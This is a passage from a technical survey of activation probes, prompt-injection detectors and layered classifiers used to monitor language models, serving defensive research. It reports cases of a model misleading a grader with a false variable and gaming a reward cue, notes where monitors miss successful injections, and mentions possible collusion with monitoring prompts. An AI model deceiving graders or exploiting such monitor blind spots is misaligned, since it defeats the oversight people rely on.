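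The last two monitors both average 0.83, but one would flag refusals and the other would blame the model for the user's plans.

A probe trained on only these four sentences could learn to detect the word "not" instead of refusal. The grid therefore needs several wordings of each role, including some in which "not" doesn't signal refusal, such as "I am not going to tell the client the real date". It also needs cases in which the model hasn't written its plan down, since a text filter could catch the examples above. The labels for these unwritten cases have to come from what the model does next.

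Alfano and colleagues tested something close to this on a large scale. They split conversations into chunks, each with one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label every chunk by working through a fixed set of policy questions. A single conversation about breaking into a server can contain a harmful request, a refusal and some harmless log-reading, so its topic alone doesn't predict the labels. In each pair of identical networks, they trained one on these labels and the other on a single label for each conversation. The scores below are AUROCs computed only over false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5.

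| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance | Finding harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per conversation | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

Two other learning rates gave the same pattern. The network trained on whole conversations was slightly better at recognising that a conversation contained harm, but far worse at locating the harm.

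Chunk labels didn't remove the confusion entirely. At the threshold meant to flag 5% of benign conversations, the finished Iris Cyber Probe flagged 21.0% of the benign chunks in harmful conversations, compared with 0.80% of the chunks in wholly benign ones. Some of these may be labelling errors, because many of the flagged chunks looked harmful when the researchers inspected them. The method also needs many labels, and detection was still improving at about a million labelled chunks. When the labelling model's answers didn't settle how to label a chunk, the researchers excluded it from training and testing, so the scores don't cover some of the most ambiguous cases.

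### Recognised attacks and successful attacks

Prompt injections allow a direct comparison between cases where a model only detects an instruction and cases where it follows it. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted five ways of reading a model's internal state to the same set of attacks on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Every input had a trusted task, such as summarising a document, followed by external content. For each model, 2,000 inputs contained an injected instruction and 1,000 did not. Language models then judged whether the response had followed the injection, and quoting, translating or refusing it did not count as following it.

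The methods look for different things:

- PIShield is a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to separate clean from injected inputs.
- The J-lens probe uses the ranks of words such as "fake" and "injection", partly at positions in the response.
- Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention has moved from the trusted task to the external content.
- The role probe measures how much the external content resembles a system message in the activations.
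- The exposure probe reads the state just before the reply. Its training labels record whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injection.

| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens probe | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
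| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and the J-lens probe detect failed attacks better than successful ones, while the other three do the opposite. On Gemma, the J-lens probe is close to chance when the attack works. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and reject, while a subtler one may be harder to recognise and more effective. If so, a monitor for the concept of injection gives its highest scores when the model is resisting the attack.

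Each AUROC compares one group of attacks with harmless inputs in the same template, so none measures how well the score separates successful attacks from failed ones. The template fixes the system message, field names and layout, but the content differs, and no attack is paired with a harmless version of itself. Suppose half the harmless inputs score 0.2 and half 0.8, while every successful attack scores 0.9. The AUROC for successful attacks is then 1. If every failed attack scores 0.5, the AUROC for failed attacks is 0.5, and the score separates successes from failures perfectly. If instead half the failed attacks score 0.1 and half 0.95, their AUROC is still 0.5, but a successful attack outscores a failed one only half the time. Attention Tracker's average scores on Qwen, 0.808 for successful attacks and 0.475 for failed ones, suggest that it is closer to the first case.

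Some of the successful attacks contain added wording that might raise a detector's score. To get more successes, the researchers appended a sentence to some failed attacks telling the model to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request, and kept only the versions that then worked. These make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. The added wording can't explain much of Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks, because that advantage is about the same in both models. It might explain some of the exposure probe's advantage, which rises from 0.06 on Qwen to 0.24 on Gemma.

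Gupta and Tembey also cite a study called BASIS that did compare attacks with one another. Its injection detector was perfect at detecting injections (AUROC 1.000) but scored only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed. A probe trained on attack success scored 0.953. An operator who wants to know whether an injection has taken effect should therefore train a probe on that outcome, and ideally test it on near-identical attacks that differ in whether they succeed.

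### Joining several readings with a rule

An operator who already has separate detectors may prefer to combine them with a logical rule like those in *GAVEL*. The rule could raise an alarm only if "deceive" is active, the model is the holder, it is the assistant's turn, and the model is about to send a message. The operator can check the last two conditions in the chat software's records. Alfano and colleagues use a simple version, with one threshold for the user's requests and another for the model's actions.

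The trouble is that all the readings can be correct while the rule is wrong. Compare two moments at which a model begins an email with "Dear":

| | First email | Second email |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening | The model is giving the client a false delivery date | The model is urging the user to correct a lie the user told the client |
| "Deceive" is active | Yes | Yes |
| A plan of the model's own is active | Yes | Yes |
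| Assistant's turn, email pending | Yes | Yes |
| Result of the rule | Alarm | Alarm |

In the second email, the plan belongs to the model and the deception to the user. Alarms for planning and deception at the same token show only that both concepts are active there. Attention copies information about several people and events to the same token, so that token may carry both the user's lie and the model's plan. Adding a detector for "the holder is the model" doesn't help unless it tracks who is doing the deceiving, because it may otherwise respond to who holds the plan.

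Rules are still useful if the readings are mostly independent. If the deception detector is active in 5% of harmless cases and an email is independently pending in 20%, both conditions hold in only 1%. But the conditions are often related, because a model that discovers a lie is likely to write to someone about it. Each extra condition also lets some dangerous cases through. If four detectors each catch 90% of dangerous cases and their misses are independent, a rule that requires all four catches $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$.

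To connect the readings, a monitor could match their binding tags, as propositional probes do for people and countries, or train one detector on the complete relation, using the grid. Attention Tracker offers a more limited connection, between a source and the coming reply. At the last position before the reply, it takes certain attention heads, chosen beforehand because injections distract them, and computes for each

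$$\text{focus} = \frac{A_{\text{task}}}{A_{\text{task}} + A_{\text{external}}}$$

where $A$ is the attention the head pays to each part of the input. The score is 1 minus the average focus. If a head puts 0.3 of its attention on the task and 0.1 on the external content, its focus is 0.75 and it contributes 0.25. If the amounts are reversed, it contributes 0.75. This is closer to a reading of use than a concept score is, but it can't identify the use completely, since a model also has to attend to an injection in order to warn the user about it.

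### Asking the model before reading it

Models often seem to combine facts about who did what only when a task requires it, and a monitor can create such a task by asking a question. Tillman and Mossing (2025) call this prompted probing in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They put the finished conversation into a new prompt, ask a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and apply a linear probe to the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer "Yes" or "No".

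They tested the method at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o, using four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, detecting wrong answers to factual questions, and telling favourable from unfavourable film reviews. They compared it with a plain probe on the last token, a probe on the highest value each sparse autoencoder feature reaches in the text, and the model's own answer.

Prompted probing generally needed the fewest labelled examples. Its advantage over the plain probe was largest when examples were scarce, and with many examples, the autoencoder probe did about as well as prompted probing. Given enough examples, all three kinds of probe could beat the model's own answer, most clearly at detecting the model's factual errors. Four tests used text of a different kind from the training data, such as other languages after training on English. Prompted probing matched or beat the plain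 probe in all four, while the autoencoder probe did worse than the plain probe in two. A classifier given both the prompted probe's score and the model's answer did no better than the stronger of the two alone.

The amount of extra computation depends on where the question goes. If it comes before the conversation, the activations for the whole conversation depend on it, so the model must reprocess the conversation for each question. Five questions about a conversation of 10,000 tokens then require about 50,000 tokens of processing. If the question comes after the conversation, the model can process the conversation once and then each question separately, which takes 10,200 tokens for five questions of 40 tokens each. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question last kept almost all of the benefit.

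None of their four tasks tests stance or holder, though. In one sample conversation, a user asks for a violent story and the assistant refuses, but the question is still whether the passage contains violence. To test binding, the question would have to name the relation, as in "Is the assistant about to mislead the client?", and the test would have to include the other rows of the grid. This experiment seems promising because the model can work out the relation itself, so the probe only has to read a yes or no.

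The method has two weaknesses that a better question wouldn't remove. When the model rereads the conversation, it may draw a conclusion it hadn't drawn at the time, so the probe may detect that later conclusion rather than the model's original intention. And a model disposed to protect its earlier output could recognise the question as a check. Tillman and Mossing warn that the monitoring prompt might then trigger collusion, and that probes which add no prompt can't trigger it this way.

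### Readers that answer in sentences

A sentence can express who is deceiving whom, which a list of words can't. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models at Anthropic to describe activations in ordinary prose. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor receives only $z$ and produces an estimate of $h$.

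Copies of the model can't do this without preparation. The researchers first fine-tuned both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. Then they trained the two parts together to reduce the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction. The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained. If guessing the average activation every time gives an error of 1.0 and the autoencoder's error is 0.3, the share is 0.7. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

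The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the sentences are true or readable. Training relies on the starting point, and on a penalty for drifting from it, to keep the text intelligible. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, so the two parts don't seem to be using a private code.

The descriptions can express relations that a J-lens list can't. During an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro (a kind of shortcut in code) after being told not to, and added a variable stating that it had used none. The descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, so they identified the deceiver, the target and the method. None of this appeared in the model's written reasoning.

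In another audit, Claude Opus 4.6 silently replaced a rigged tool's wrong answer with the correct one, the same kind of case in which the J-lens had shown "hiding". The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, not before, so the researchers concluded that the model was registering a mismatch rather than planning to deceive. An attribution graph supported this conclusion by tracing the answer mainly to a result the model had computed before calling the tool. The timing of the concept helped to establish its role here, but much of the evidence came from the graph.

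Researchers can also use the autoencoders to test a relation by editing it. In one experiment, the system prompt said that even numbers would be rewarded, and Opus 4.6 gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The same procedure could in principle change "the user is deceiving the client" to "the assistant is deceiving the client" and yield a direction for the holder. However, the effect on odd and even numbers was fragile, and a similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

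### Sentences the activation does not support

The verbaliser is a full language model, and its descriptions can contain invented claims. For an activation from a text about Korean royal records, the description may name a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these claims against the original texts and found that those about the general theme were true more often than those about specific details. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to be used to check any single sentence.

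This pattern is awkward for the binding problem because the presence of deception in a passage is a theme, while the identity of the deceiver is a detail. The part of the description that a monitor needs most may therefore be among the less reliable. The error rates come from claims about the input text, where the answer is known, and claims about the model's intentions can't be checked that way. A useful intermediate test would run an autoencoder on sentences such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" with the roles reversed, and count how often the description gets the roles right.

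A correct description can still be misread. The researchers used the autoencoder to find transcripts in which Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and used a language model to check the descriptions for signs of suspicion. It flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned evaluations because they were the topic, and the language model misclassified those mentions as signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test.

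The method takes too much computation for continuous monitoring. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript requires generating five million tokens. Describing a sample of 50 tokens reduces this to 25,000 but can miss the important parts of the transcript. In the blackmail scenario, suspicion of a test appeared less often in the sampled descriptions than in the model's own written reasoning, apparently because the model expressed it in only a small part of a long response.

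Activation oracles are a related kind of reader that answers specific questions about an activation. A user could ask one who is deceiving whom, but the question itself could lead the oracle to give a plausible answer that the activation may not support. In the same study, small changes in the wording of a question changed the oracles' scores by about 10%. In *Anthropic's Activation Oracles*, Stanley suggests using them to investigate after a monitor that uses less compute has raised an alarm, and treating their answers as hypotheses.

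### A cheap alarm and a slower reader

Laboratories that use probes in deployment mostly don't expect the probe to determine a concept's role. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now run systems in which a probe screens the traffic first. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no computation. A language model can then read only the few transcripts with suspicious probe scores.

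The systems differ in how they handle a high score. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. A request that scores at or below $\tau_1$ passes, one between the two goes to a language model, and one at or above $\tau_2$ counts as an attack without further review. Combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash, this had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The design is sensible if a very high score is strong evidence of the request's purpose. But if dense attack vocabulary can produce such a score, a detailed question about a past breach could count as an attack without reaching the language model, which might have cleared it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's system, a flag from the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal. That paper also reports that the errors of a probe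 and a separate classifier are more independent than those of two separate classifiers, so the two combine well.

Kramár and colleagues give unusually clear figures on how often classifiers flag harmless discussion. Their "hard negatives" include requests to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, requests to check code for weaknesses, and long conversations about security that never turn malicious. The table shows the rates for three classifiers.

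| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts | Short security requests | Security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 19.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.71% | 13.11% |

All three classifiers flagged harmless security talk far more often than ordinary prompts. The slower classifiers were no better than the probe at avoiding this error, and Flash was clearly worse, so reading the full text doesn't guarantee that a classifier will tell mention from use. The probe had an advantage because its training data included hard negatives, but the data used to set its threshold did not. The error measure used to rank the classifiers also counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as much as one on a hard negative. The researchers consider occasional flags on such discussions acceptable, which is reasonable for users who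 rarely encounter them but less so for someone who works in security.

The slower reader's errors matter a great deal because the probe sends it difficult cases. Suppose 10 of 100,000 conversations are dangerous, and the probe passes on 9 of them along with 5,000 harmless ones. If the reader confirms 8 of the 9 and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, there are 58 alarms, 8 of them real. But the 5,000 are likely to include many refusals, novels and security lessons. If the reader wrongly confirms 10% of them, there are 508 alarms, and fewer than 2% are real. An operator should therefore measure the reader's error rate on cases the probe has flagged rather than on ordinary traffic.

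A second stage can also discard correct alarms. On the test set of Alfano and colleagues, the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7% of harmful chunks when calibrated to the same 5% target, while the probe caught 93.1%. A system that required both to agree before raising an alarm could catch at most 72.7%. Kimi K3 raised fewer false alarms on benign coding sessions, flagging 1 of 3,217 at that setting, while the probe flagged 18.

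Most of this experience comes from an easier version of the problem. The system that Kramár and colleagues describe reads only what users send, so any harmful intention belongs to the user, and the classifier has to distinguish a request for help with an attack from a question about one. When the concern is the model's own conduct, it is also unclear whose intention it is, and the transcript may not show this. The later layers of OpenAI's monitoring can compare what the model reported with what it did, but only after it has acted. Before then, a monitor could use the probe's alarm to choose a few tokens for a natural language autoencoder to describe, which would keep the compute manageable. The description could help investigators judge whose plan it is and decide what to test next.
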